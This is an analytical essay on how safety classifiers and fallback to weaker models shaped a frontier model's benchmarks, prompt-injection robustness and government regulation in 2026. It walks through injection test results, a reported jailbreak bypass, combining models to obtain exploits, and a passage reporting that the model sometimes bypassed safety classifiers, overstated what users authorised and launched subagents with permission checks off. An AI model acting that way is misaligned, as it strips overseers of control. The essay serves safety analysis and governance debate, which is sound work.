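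The way refusals are scored can barely change an overall average while greatly changing the results for some subjects. Vals AI's overall index for Fable 5 was 75.14% with fallback and 74.92% when every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, the same change lowered the score by nearly 38 points. A company that chose Fable 5 by the overall index would learn almost nothing about how the service handles chemists' questions.

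Agents' Last Exam shows a similar problem. Its evaluators put the composite score at 22.0%, behind GPT-5.5 at 24.0%, and said that Fable had refused about 35% of the tasks. These figures are slightly inconsistent. The scores were 17.6% on the diverted tasks and 22.8% on the rest, so diverting 35% of the tasks would give a composite score of about 21%. The evaluators may have counted refusals and diverted tasks differently, which is easy to do when one task can involve two models.

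In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz proposed that Anthropic publish both models' scores on every benchmark, along with the share of tasks that triggered a safeguard. With those three numbers, anyone could calculate the loss on affected tasks as above. Anthropic has published all three for very few tests.

### The July reruns

When Fable 5 returned in July with a stricter cybersecurity classifier, many users thought the model itself had become worse. According to paddo, a rerun by the benchmarking group BridgeBench soon showed that the weights were the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. A rerun can show that scores fell, and logs can show which model answered, but neither can prove that the weights are unchanged, because only Anthropic can inspect them.

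Better evidence comes from comparing tasks the classifier should affect with tasks it shouldn't. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* did this with the company's own APEX benchmarks:

| Type of task | Fable 5, June | Fable 5, July |
|---|---|---|
| Software: integration | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| Software: debugging from the records of a running system | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| Professional services, done by agents | 43.6% | 43.3% |

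Nearly all of the loss was in debugging. If Anthropic had weakened the model in general, performance on the professional tasks should have dropped too, but it barely changed. This pattern fits a classifier that misclassifies debugging as an attack, which Anthropic had warned would sometimes happen. This explanation is a good inference, but it is unconfirmed because Mercor didn't publish the number of fallbacks.

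Fable's overall software score fell from about 65.5% to 54.8%. Its lead over Opus 4.8, which scored 45.3%, shrank from about 20 points to 9.5, though it still came first on Mercor's leaderboard. Teams that used Fable mainly to write new code would hardly have noticed the change, but a team maintaining a live service would have lost much of what it was paying for.

Mercor compared two versions of the composite service, not the service with the bare model, so these losses are in addition to any the June classifiers had already caused.

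### How often requests fall back

Anthropic's launch figure of less than 5% of sessions is an average, and tests of particular kinds of work gave very different rates:

| Work | Who measured it | Share that triggered the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| All Fable 5 sessions, on average | Anthropic | Less than 5% |
| Ten tests in the Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | About 8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Anthropic | 20.9% |
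| Agents' Last Exam | The test's evaluators | About 35% |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions | Vals AI | Nearly 100% |

Some of these rates are per session and others are per task or question, so they aren't strictly comparable. Benchmarks also contain far more hard science than ordinary traffic does. Even so, the rates vary so much that the average is a poor guide for any particular customer. The biologist's rate has since fallen because Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August, but *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) noted that virology and toxicology stayed blocked. A toxicologist may therefore still have a rate close to the one Vals AI found in June.

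None of these figures is a false-positive rate, because some flagged requests really were the kind Anthropic wanted to stop. An outsider would have to read the flagged requests to estimate that rate, and most of the public evidence is individual complaints. Agents' Last Exam reports that science questions were flagged as "cybersecurity or biology". One Hacker News commenter, who claimed to be in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, said Fable was still unusable for detection engineering, the work of writing rules that spot attacks. paddo, who relays the comment, rightly treats it as an anecdote.

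Complaints like these can't establish how common false positives are, but they repeatedly involve security work, debugging and laboratory science, where the benchmark results also show losses. Axios described the interventions as a major complaint among developers. It reported that Anthropic had called its June safeguards deliberately conservative and said it would improve them over time.

Anthropic reports fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than Fable 5 had at launch. It also says that the new classifiers are still more likely to fire than those on Opus 5, and that it widened the safety margin because the model is better at cyberattacks. These statements are compatible because a more precise classifier can make fewer mistakes on plainly harmless requests while its owner deliberately blocks more borderline ones.

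### Why long tasks suffer most

Suppose the developer with the crash report tells an agent to find and fix the bug instead of asking questions in a chat. The agent opens the source files, runs the program, searches the web for the error message and reads a security notice about a similar flaw. It may call the model a hundred times. A classifier can flag any of the text the agent reads, including the security notice, which the developer never saw.

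A small chance of a flag on each call adds up. If the chance is 0.5% and the calls are independent, the chance of at least one flag in 100 calls is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^100 ≈ 39%

A rate of 0.5% per call is not far-fetched. If the average session had ten calls, it would give just under 5% of sessions with a flag, which is Anthropic's upper limit for June. The chance rises quickly with the length of the task:

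| Calls in the task | At 0.5% per call | At 0.2% per call |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 2% |
| 100 | 39% | 18% |
| 500 | 92% | 63% |

The second column of results applies a 60% cut, about the drop in cybersecurity false positives that MacRumors (2026) reported for Claude Code users with Fable 5.1. Even with that cut, a long enough task would probably trigger a flag.

Calls within one task aren't independent, because they share the same files and purpose. A harmless task about web design may run for 500 calls without a flag, while a harmless one about login code gets several. At the same average flag rate, this clustering means fewer tasks are affected than the table suggests, but those tasks are flagged more often.

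If the weaker model keeps the task after the first flag, that flag also affects every later call. When each call in an agent's 100-call task has an independent 0.5% chance of being flagged, the weaker model handles about 22% of the calls on average. At 0.2%, it still handles almost 10%.

### Subagents, retries and dead ends

Splitting a task among several agents reduces this effect because each agent falls back separately. Suppose the developer's agent divides its 100 calls equally among ten subagents. The chance of at least one flag is still 39%, but each flag now affects at most ten calls. The expected share of the work that Opus handles drops from 22% to about 3%.

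However, the weaker model's work can also spread through a subagent's report. If one subagent falls back to Opus 4.8 while diagnosing the overwrite, the main agent builds on that model's diagnosis. Unless the developer's program passes on the model's name, the main agent has no reason to check that result more carefully than the other nine. If the report also repeats the passage that triggered the flag, the main agent's next call may be flagged too.

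If the developer forgot to turn on fallback for a subagent's calls, a flagged call returns a refusal and the main agent may get nothing back. Most programs retry a failed call, which makes sense when a server is busy but is useless here, because the same model will block the call again. Bricken and colleagues advise developers to send the request to the fallback model instead, and to have the program keep using that model afterward.

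A classifier can also block Fable while it is writing an instruction for a tool, such as a command to edit a file. The unfinished instruction is not valid data, and if a program passes it on to Opus 4.8, the next call will fail. Anthropic's own fallback leaves it out, but developers who build their own have to remove it themselves. Edits that Fable has already made stay in place, so Opus may have to finish a repair in which half the files follow a plan it can't see.

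Running many agents at once also makes it more likely that the fallback model will be unavailable. A company that uses Opus 4.8 only as a fallback may have little reason to reserve much capacity on it. A small amount is enough when flags are spread out over time. But if 200 agents read the same flagged file in the same minute, they all need Opus 4.8 at once, and some of their requests may exceed the company's limit and end in refusals.

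Results on Toolathlon, a test of office and web tasks that involve hundreds of tools, give some idea of how often classifiers end an agent's task without a result. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on it with classifiers and with fallback to Opus 4.8. The classifiers intervened in 15 of 324 trials. In 11 of those, the weaker model did some or all of the work, and in the other four the trial ended without a result. Anthropic doesn't explain why those four had no fallback.

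Those 15 trials were a small part of the test, and Fable 5.1 was about as consistent as the other models tested. It completed 73.1% of the tasks in all three attempts, the same share as Mythos 5 and Opus 5, which Anthropic ran without classifiers. When flags are this rare, the composite is hard to distinguish from a single model.

### Prompt injection and the weaker model

Fallback to a weaker model can make an agent less secure as well as worse at its work. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in an email, file or web page that an agent will read, hoping the agent will obey it. The user, who has done nothing wrong, may lose private data or money. If a classifier has moved the task to a weaker model, the user's safety depends on how well that model resists such instructions.

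For Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran its injection tests with fallback on for the first time, so the results describe the service that customers use. The following results are without the extra protections that Anthropic adds in its products:

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Share that fell back | Attacks that succeeded after fallback | Attacks that succeeded on Fable itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of known attacks | 23% | 1 of 1,653 | 4 of 5,471 |
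| Coding, adaptive attacker | 95% | 9.77% | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 64% | About 89% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Operating a desktop | 10% | 1 of about 280 | 1 of about 2,520 |
| Using a browser | 16% | 21 of about 176 | 8 of about 924 |

(The 89% follows from Anthropic's overall success rate of 56.87%, since every success came from the 64% of requests that fell back. The approximate counts come from its percentages.)

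paddo summarised these results as showing that every successful attack ran on the fallback model. That is true of the two coding tests but not of the other three. On the benchmark of known attacks, which the security firm Gray Swan built from public competitions, the two models were equally robust. The coding and browser results are still striking. In the browser test, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time in sessions that fell back and about 0.9% of the time in the rest.

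The choice of fallback model matters. After a fallback, 20 of about 121 attempted browser attacks succeeded when Opus 4.8 took over, compared with one of about 55 when Opus 5 did. The attacks were not the same, because Opus 5 received the biology flags and Opus 4.8 the cybersecurity ones, but the difference in success rates is large enough to suggest that the older model is a weak point.

In the first coding test, rerouting to Opus 4.8 made Fable 5.1 more vulnerable to attack than Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model. Attacks succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 0.3% against Sonnet 5. Nearly all of Fable's requests went to Opus 4.8, while none of Sonnet's did.

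#### Were the tests built to trigger the classifiers?

As paddo also points out, these tests don't represent ordinary use. The coding tests consist of attacks, many of them involving the kind of material that the cybersecurity classifier is meant to catch, so it is unsurprising that it fired on 95% of requests. Ordinary programming triggers it far less often, so real injections should not be expected to succeed 9% of the time. The attacker in these tests could also practise on the test scenarios and try each one 200 times, which a real attacker usually can't do.

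This reply disposes of the headline rates. It has less force against the difference between the two models, because some ordinary sessions do fall back. Suppose that 5% of browser sessions fall back, and that attacks succeed at the rates in Anthropic's test. The overall success rate would be

0.05 × 11.9% + 0.95 × 0.87% ≈ 1.4%

instead of 0.87% if Fable answered everything. Even rare fallback would then raise the number of successful attacks by more than half. The true increase could be larger, since an attacker writes part of what the classifier reads, and sessions under attack may fall back more often than ordinary ones.

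It could also be smaller. The attacks that led the classifier to move a session may have been the ones most likely to work on any model, so Fable's perfect record in the coding tests may be partly due to easier attacks. Anthropic could settle this by running the same attacks on Mythos 5.1 with the classifiers off, but it has concentrated its injection tests on the public version.

The extra protections matter more in practice than the choice of model. Anthropic runs separate probes that look for injected instructions in what an agent reads. With the probes on, the success rate of attacks on Fable 5.1 fell from 9.26% to 2.05% in the first coding test and from 56.87% to 12.80% in the second. In the browser test, the probes and a check on the agent's actions stopped all 1,100 attempts. Most users of Anthropic's own products are therefore much better protected than the table suggests. Developers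 who build agents on the API without such protections are more exposed. If their agent can read private email or spend money, they might reasonably turn fallback off and let a flagged task stop.

### Alignment of the whole service

Fallback can also change how the service responds to harmful requests. Anthropic tests this with an automated audit in which one model plays users and operators who try to draw out bad behaviour, and another model scores the result. In about 720 of these investigations, Fable 5.1 with its safeguards was rated slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1, although the two share the same weights.

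This happens because Fable 5.1 would have refused some of the flagged requests itself, but when a classifier fires first, the request goes to an older model that is sometimes more willing to help. The service's strongest model therefore doesn't handle the requests that look most suspicious. Opus 4.8 again seems the more likely source of the problem, because Opus 5 behaved slightly better than Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's main audit.

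Anthropic's defence is that the weaker model is also less able to do harm. At scores this low, it says, the audit mostly measures whether a model is willing to give slight help, not how useful that help is. This is persuasive for cyberattacks, where Opus 4.8 is far behind, but less so for harms that need little skill, such as writing a threatening letter. However, a request for such a letter would seldom trigger a cybersecurity or biology classifier.

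The two models also differed in both their classifiers and what happened after a flag. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with every classifier and with fallback. It ran Mythos 5.1 without the cybersecurity classifiers, and a flag from any of the others ended the exchange instead of passing it to another model. Blocking may therefore account for part of Mythos's better score. To isolate the effect of fallback, Anthropic would have to run Fable twice with the same classifiers, once with fallback and once with blocking.

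Combining models can create risks that testing each one alone would miss. According to paddo, Trajectory Labs, the security firm that had tested Fable 5's safeguards, failed to get a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone in 74 hours and 6,500 requests, but obtained four when it also used a second, weaker model.

An agent may also work around the safeguards. While monitoring its own staff's use of the 5.1 model, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model bypassed a safety classifier or a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started subagents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic saw no sign of a hidden goal and thinks the model was trying to finish the user's task. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. If calls are independent, a task of 100 calls still has up to about a 1% chance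 of including at least one such case.

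## Changing the classifiers after release as a form of governance

Between June and August 2026, Anthropic repeatedly changed what the public could do with Fable 5 without announcing any change to the model's weights. In July, some coding requests that Fable had answered in June went to Opus 4.8 instead. In August, Fable answered many biology questions that had gone to a weaker model in July. Anthropic made these changes in the software that surrounds the model and handles every request.

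Suppose the cybersecurity classifier gives the developer's crash report a score of 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, so Fable answers. If the provider lowers the threshold to 0.3, the same report goes to Opus 4.8. If the provider then retrains the classifier on more examples of ordinary debugging, the score may drop to 0.1, and Fable answers again. The provider could also replace Opus 4.8 with a better fallback model, or add the developer to the list of exempt users. None of these changes requires retraining Fable, and each can take effect with the next request. A company that lets people download its model's weights can't make such changes to copies that people have already downloaded.

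In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised to reduce false positives "as we update and refine the safeguards after launch". Three days later, the US government forced a change in the opposite direction.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. SiliconANGLE, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it. The White House then asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

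The government's supporters say Amodei would do neither. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Amodei had called the bypass a minor risk and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a senior official who called export controls "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate. Anthropic argued in those calls that the bypass was simple and that people could get the same results from other models.

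On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get government approval before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, and it warned of criminal and civil penalties, Fortune (2026) reported. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

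Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards. The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, with a classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging more often than before.

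*Fable's Return and Fallout*, a DeepLearning.AI article, calls this the first time a government's intervention led a company to suspend general access to a model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered an essay Amodei had published on 10 June, two days before the order, asking for mandatory testing of advanced models. The dispute wasn't about whether governments should ever intervene in this way.

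### Was the bypass serious?

Many security specialists thought the government had overreacted. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she called the response "way out of line" with the report's contents and said AI models need to help defenders in exactly this way. Nearly 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions. Their view fits Anthropic's tests, in which much weaker models matched what Fable had done.

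Officials maintained that the bypass had unlocked dangerous capabilities. They didn't publish their evidence, but the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, made a good case for taking the bypass seriously. Anthropic itself considered Fable too dangerous for the public without its safeguards. The Center for AI Safety argued that if someone can easily get past those safeguards, the model could pose a foreseeable risk large enough that it would justify intervention if it came from another technology.

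Anthropic and the officials were partly answering different questions. Anthropic showed that the reported answers gave an attacker little help, while officials had to consider what else the same technique might produce. A comparison based on the tasks in Amazon's report can't show that. A better test would apply the technique to tasks that only the strongest model does well, such as building full Firefox exploits, where Mythos 5 succeeded ten times as often as Opus 4.8. If the technique failed on those tasks, it would be a minor problem even if it always worked on easy ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it has not published such a test.

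CAISI's opinion counts against the order. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the original and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". But a strong safeguard can still have a serious gap, and this is Anthropic's summary of the finding. According to the Center for AI Safety, officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the summary.

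The bypass alone also doesn't easily explain why the order restricted only foreigners, since an American criminal could have used the technique as easily as a foreign one. The restriction makes more sense if officials were mainly worried about China, as Semafor reported. If so, a classifier that blocks one technique did little to address their concern.

On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right that the answers in the report did not justify withdrawing the model from everyone. It is less clear whether the technique could have done more. Anthropic might have avoided the suspension by offering to block the technique while the two sides investigated.

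### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how bad a jailbreak was. When Fable returned, Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

| Criterion | A jailbreak scores low if | It scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
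| Breadth | It works on a narrow target | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already public |

In July, Anthropic turned these into a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor adds up the scores on the four criteria to get a provisional level, and may then raise it but not lower it. A jailbreak that provides no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

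If, as Anthropic says, other models could do everything in the report, the Amazon bypass would probably be CJS-0. Officials would presumably have disputed the first score, so the scale would not have ended the argument. But it would have narrowed the argument to whether existing tools can do the same thing, which both sides could test.

Adding up the scores is questionable. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain, 4 for breadth and 0 on the other two criteria gets the same total as one that scores 2 on all four. The first might let a few highly skilled attackers do enormous damage, and the second might let many people do a moderate amount. A government worried about foreign intelligence services would care far more about the first. Assessors can raise its level if they think the total understates the danger, but then the result depends on their judgement again.

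*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, notes that Anthropic's draft scale for scoring jailbreaks is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which companies use to rate ordinary software flaws. That system is useful because many organisations share it. Anthropic has adopted the draft's terms, reporting in September that it had no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak" for Fable 5, Opus 5 or the new Fable 5.1. But a company has an interest in giving jailbreaks of its own product low scores, so the scale could settle disputes like the one in June only if governments and rivals used it too.

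Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as those attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, it will start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It also promised that a team would watch for reports around the clock, and it opened a bounty programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5.

### Loosening the rules

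Anthropic began using its new biology classifier on 6 August, after experts inside and outside the company had commented on the new rules. Fable was now much more likely to answer questions about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology. Research-level questions still went to Opus 5.

Anthropic applied the update first to its own apps and API, with the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft "to follow". For a time, two customers who chose the same model and asked the same medical question could get answers from different models because they had bought access from different companies.

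In September, Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity rules when it released Fable 5.1. The new model could search for software flaws more freely than Fable 5, but requests to run penetration tests, generate exploits or search compiled programs for flaws still went to Opus.

Anthropic said in one passage that the new safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives, and in another it told users of Claude Code to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different measures. A drop in interventions alone can't show how far false positives fell, or whether the classifier still catches harmful requests. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times, and 80 of those were mistakes. A 60% cut in interventions leaves 40. If the classifier still catches the 20 harmful requests, mistakes have fallen from 80 to 20, or by 75%. If all 40 remaining interventions are mistakes, mistakes have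 only halved, and the classifier now misses every harmful request it used to catch.

The 85% figure for biology also changed meaning. In August, Anthropic said that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85%. In September, it said the same update had made the classifier fire 85% less often on harmless elementary biology and medical questions. Both statements can be true of the same traffic only if almost all the original fallbacks were harmless elementary questions. If a fifth of them had been research questions that still trigger the classifier, total fallbacks would have fallen by only 68%. So either the launch classifier was very imprecise, or Anthropic measured the two figures on different requests.

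Anthropic handled a third change, in September, more carefully. To make Claude's abilities harder to copy, it no longer let new API accounts edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping Claude's record of its reasoning. Existing accounts could continue as before until future models came out, and a help page explained how to adapt. This gave developers of existing products time to prepare, which customers did not have in July.

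### The November release pause

Later in the autumn, Anthropic stopped relying on post-release updates alone. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". According to the passage quoted in Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the classifiers did not meet the standard that Anthropic thinks more capable models require. The pause had already delayed some launches. In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, to improve security and alignment.

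Anthropic could presumably have avoided the pause by making its classifiers broader, as it did for biology when it released Fable 5. The pause suggests that broader classifiers were no longer enough. A broad classifier doesn't stop the strongest jailbreaks, and a more capable model gives a successful attacker more help.

The standard is unclear. It could be a maximum rate of missed attacks, the time experts need to find a universal jailbreak, or an acceptable rate of false positives. Without a published standard, outsiders won't be able to tell whether Anthropic ends the pause because the classifiers have improved or because a rival has released a stronger model.

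Some signs suggest that Anthropic is serious. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more. Its shares rose by about 7% after the essay appeared. This may have had other causes, but it suggests that investors did not expect the delays to be very costly.

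Anthropic can nevertheless end the pause whenever it likes. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing dangerous capabilities, it had promised to stop scaling up or deploying models that approached certain thresholds until adequate safeguards were ready. It dropped that promise earlier in 2026, as PC Gamer reported, so its current leaders could have decided against the November pause.

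### Is this a good way to govern a model?

The best argument for changing classifiers after release is speed. Anthropic built a new classifier, had the government test it and got the export controls lifted in 18 days. A legislature could hardly have written a rule in that time. Retraining Fable to remove its knowledge of software flaws would probably have made it worse at ordinary programming.

So far, Anthropic has tightened its cybersecurity safeguards faster than it has loosened them. It satisfied the government in 18 days but took until September to undo much of the resulting inconvenience. Some of this difference is justified, because a company that loosens a classifier has to check that it still catches attacks. But a successful attack would also embarrass Anthropic far more than an interruption to a developer's work. If the company overestimates how much a jailbreak matters, users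 may face overly strict safeguards for months.

A classifier can also be more targeted than the alternatives. Withdrawing Fable cut off novelists and accountants as well as hackers, while the July classifier didn't affect most of the novelists' and accountants' work. It was still much less precise than the 99% figure suggests. That figure measures how often the classifier blocks the reported technique and doesn't count the other requests it blocks. Fable's score on Mercor's debugging test fell by 19 points when the model returned.

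Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* also objects that the filter leaves Fable's abilities intact and does nothing about techniques nobody has found yet. The first objection applies to every classifier. The claim about undiscovered techniques is too strong if the new training examples also taught the classifier to recognise similar ones, but a high success rate against the reported technique isn't evidence that they did. Testers would have to check this with variations that Anthropic hadn't used in training.

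A provider that is unsure how much to restrict benefits from being able to change its classifiers after release. If a restriction turns out to be pointless, Anthropic can remove it without releasing a new model. However, attackers keep whatever they obtained before a fix, and a company that lost a contract because its coding tool was unavailable for 19 days does not get the contract back. A provider may also remove a safeguard when it becomes inconvenient, because removing it is easy.

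### Private rules and unannounced changes

Anthropic wrote most of these rules itself. Its July list for Fable 5 classes cybersecurity work as prohibited (such as ransomware), high-risk (such as exploit development), low-risk (such as scanning public systems) or benign (such as debugging). The company reserves the right to add or remove prohibited uses. It publishes an address for comments but doesn't promise consultation or advance notice.

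Private rule-making is not unusual, since every software company decides what its product will do. Anthropic also knows more about Fable's abilities than a regulator would, and its list is much clearer than a bare ban on harmful use. The objection is stronger when only a few companies have models at this level, since customers who dislike one company's rules have few alternatives.

One of the July rules was almost impossible for a customer to apply. Anthropic aimed to block searches for flaws that "other widely available models cannot" find, so a developer would have had to test the other models first to know whether a search was permitted. Each time a rival released a better model, more searches became acceptable, so the boundary could also move without any edit to the list. Comparison with other models is a sensible way to measure danger, but people who are supposed to follow a rule should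 be able to know in advance what it covers.

Customers can check for unannounced changes themselves. A company could save 200 typical harmless requests and send them to Fable each week. If 3 fall back to a weaker model one week and 25 the next, Anthropic has probably changed something. The company would find out before its own customers did, though it wouldn't know the reason for the change. Security firms would benefit most from this kind of monitoring, but their test requests are the most likely to make their accounts look suspicious.

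### Evaluations that go out of date

Any change to a classifier can make earlier test results obsolete, as the benchmark reruns in July showed. UK AISI tested Fable 5's safeguards around the launch in June, and Anthropic replaced the cybersecurity classifier before the end of the month. CAISI tested the replacement, and Anthropic changed the rules again in September. Each result may still be informative because the systems have much in common, but none of the testers could say how secure the next version would be.

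Anthropic commissioned two outside organisations to test the new cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5.1 and had Gray Swan run automated attacks against them. This is good practice for a major release, but smaller updates are harder to cover because a full round of testing can take longer than the update itself. A provider could keep a fixed set of recorded attacks and harmless requests, test every new version on it, and pay for new expert attacks only when the results change noticeably or the rules become looser.

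A change to the fallback model can matter as much as a change to the classifier. When Anthropic switched Fable's biology fallback from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, flagged users began receiving help from a different model, so earlier estimates of how much help an attacker could get were out of date. Loosening Opus 5's own safeguards would have the same effect. Anyone evaluating Fable's safety therefore has to track at least two models and the classifiers on both.

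### Pressure from governments and competitors

The July classifier mainly blocked what Anthropic considered routine defensive work. If Anthropic was right, the change made the model less useful to defenders without making the public much safer, and its main benefit was that the government lifted the order. A provider that can change its rules in days is easy to pressure in this way, because it can't credibly say that compliance would take a year.

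One person told Axios that the order amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime" because no company would now defy the White House. Later events partly support this. The executive order Trump signed on 2 June only asked companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release, but by July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, OpenAI had launched its GPT-5.6 models after a preview that the government required.

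The government has also pressed Anthropic to weaken its safeguards. In February, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic declined to provide a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. An official who could privately demand changes to classifiers might therefore use that power for purposes largely unrelated to preventing misuse.

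The best protection against this is a public procedure with stated evidence, a stated standard and a way to appeal. The June order fell well short of that. An administration official told Axios that the government didn't see other models as national security threats, although Anthropic had found that several could produce the same results. When members of Congress later questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, he declined to confirm or deny a report about Jassy's role, according to S&P Global. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls for a predictable and transparent process. The article discloses that DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board, but Anthropic asked for much the same thing when Fable returned.

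A company that loses customers to a less restricted rival has a reason to narrow its classifiers. While Fable was offline, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 took first place in rankings of the models people could still use. Competitive pressure can be healthy because it forces companies to care about false positives, but it is dangerous when every company loosens a useful safeguard because it expects the others to do so.

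### What laws and evaluators check

US law has few rules about individual classifiers. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. A classifier update doesn't change the model's weights, so it may not count as a modification even if it greatly changes what users can do. The EU's AI Act is broader, requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A classifier is one way to reduce them, but the Act doesn't specify where to set its threshold.

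Anthropic has made more specific promises to the US government. It will let officials test both the model and its safeguards before a broad release if the model significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security. It will also share for testing any new safeguards it later builds in response to a significant jailbreak. These promises cover the tightening of classifiers better than the loosening. Neither covers the August biology update, which came long after Fable's release and responded to false positives, even though a looser classifier is more likely to let an attack through.

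Congress may go further with a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, which would require independent audits of frontier developers. The bill would override local laws on AI development but keep those on deployment, which could leave states free to regulate classifiers. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wants federal law to require tests by government agencies or organisations they license, and to block models that become much more capable without better safeguards. Blocking such models by law would make a pause like the one in November compulsory.

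Evaluators who work inside the company may be better placed than an outside auditor to follow frequent changes. Johnson reports that Anthropic has brought in METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, as well as SecureBio and Accenture. An evaluator with an employee's access could read the classifier's rules, see the results of failed versions, ask why the company chose a certain threshold, and see changes that Anthropic never announces. How much this helps the public depends on whether the evaluators' agreed work includes the classifiers and on what they can publish.

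### Who is responsible for a bad classifier?

If a provider loosens a classifier and someone then uses the model in an attack, a court may have to decide whether the provider was careless. Amodei argues that AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying AI regulations should not by itself protect them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability is not enough on its own. Under the standard they support, CAISI's approval of the July classifier would not by itself be a defense for Anthropic after an attack.

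Liability for attacks could make false positives worse. In the earlier examples, falling back to Opus 4.8 was worthwhile if the chance of harm was above 1 in 3,001, with a cost of 0.2 units to an innocent user and 600 units of harm averted. Suppose the provider has to pay for all the harm from attacks but bears only a tenth of the cost to innocent users, through cancelled subscriptions. Its own threshold then becomes

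0.02 / (0.02 + 600) ≈ 1 in 30,000

so it would divert requests that are ten times less likely to be harmful than the public interest justifies. To correct this, someone has to make false positives more expensive for the provider. Business customers could negotiate refunds for excessive fallbacks, and regulators could require companies to publish false-positive rates for affected professions such as security and medicine.

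Responsibility is harder to assign when a government asks for the change. If a hospital can't investigate a break-in because of a classifier that officials demanded, Anthropic can blame the government, and the government can say that Anthropic designed the classifier. A public record of who asked for the change and what evidence they gave would at least show whom to question.

### What a change log should contain

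Anthropic announces its larger updates, but the details are spread over news posts, help pages and system cards. The August biology update is one of the best documented, so it is a fair test of how close the company comes to a usable change log:

| What a log entry should state | What Anthropic published about the August update |
|---|---|
| Date and platforms | 6 August on its own apps and API; other clouds later, with no date |
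| What changed | The classifier's rules and training data |
| Reason, and who asked for the change | To reduce false positives; Anthropic's own decision |
| Requests affected | Symptoms, lab results and school biology allowed; virology, toxicology and molecular design still diverted |
| Effect on harmless requests | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| Effect on harmful requests | Still "generally" caught, with no rate |
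| Who tested it | Anthropic, after experts commented on the rules |
| Earlier test results that no longer apply | Not stated |
| Version number | Not stated |

The first five entries would answer most of an ordinary user's questions. The gaps matter more to people who have to decide whether the service is safe. Without a rate for missed harmful requests, they can't tell how much protection, if any, Anthropic gave up to reduce false positives. Every percentage also needs a definition that stays the same across entries, which would have prevented the confusion over the September figures.

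A public log of classifier changes could help attackers, particularly if it described a jailbreak that still worked on some platforms. Software companies handle a similar risk by fixing a flaw before publishing the details. An AI company could log the date and general subject of an urgent change immediately, then add the test results once every platform had the new classifier. It wouldn't need to publish the exact threshold or the examples closest to it.

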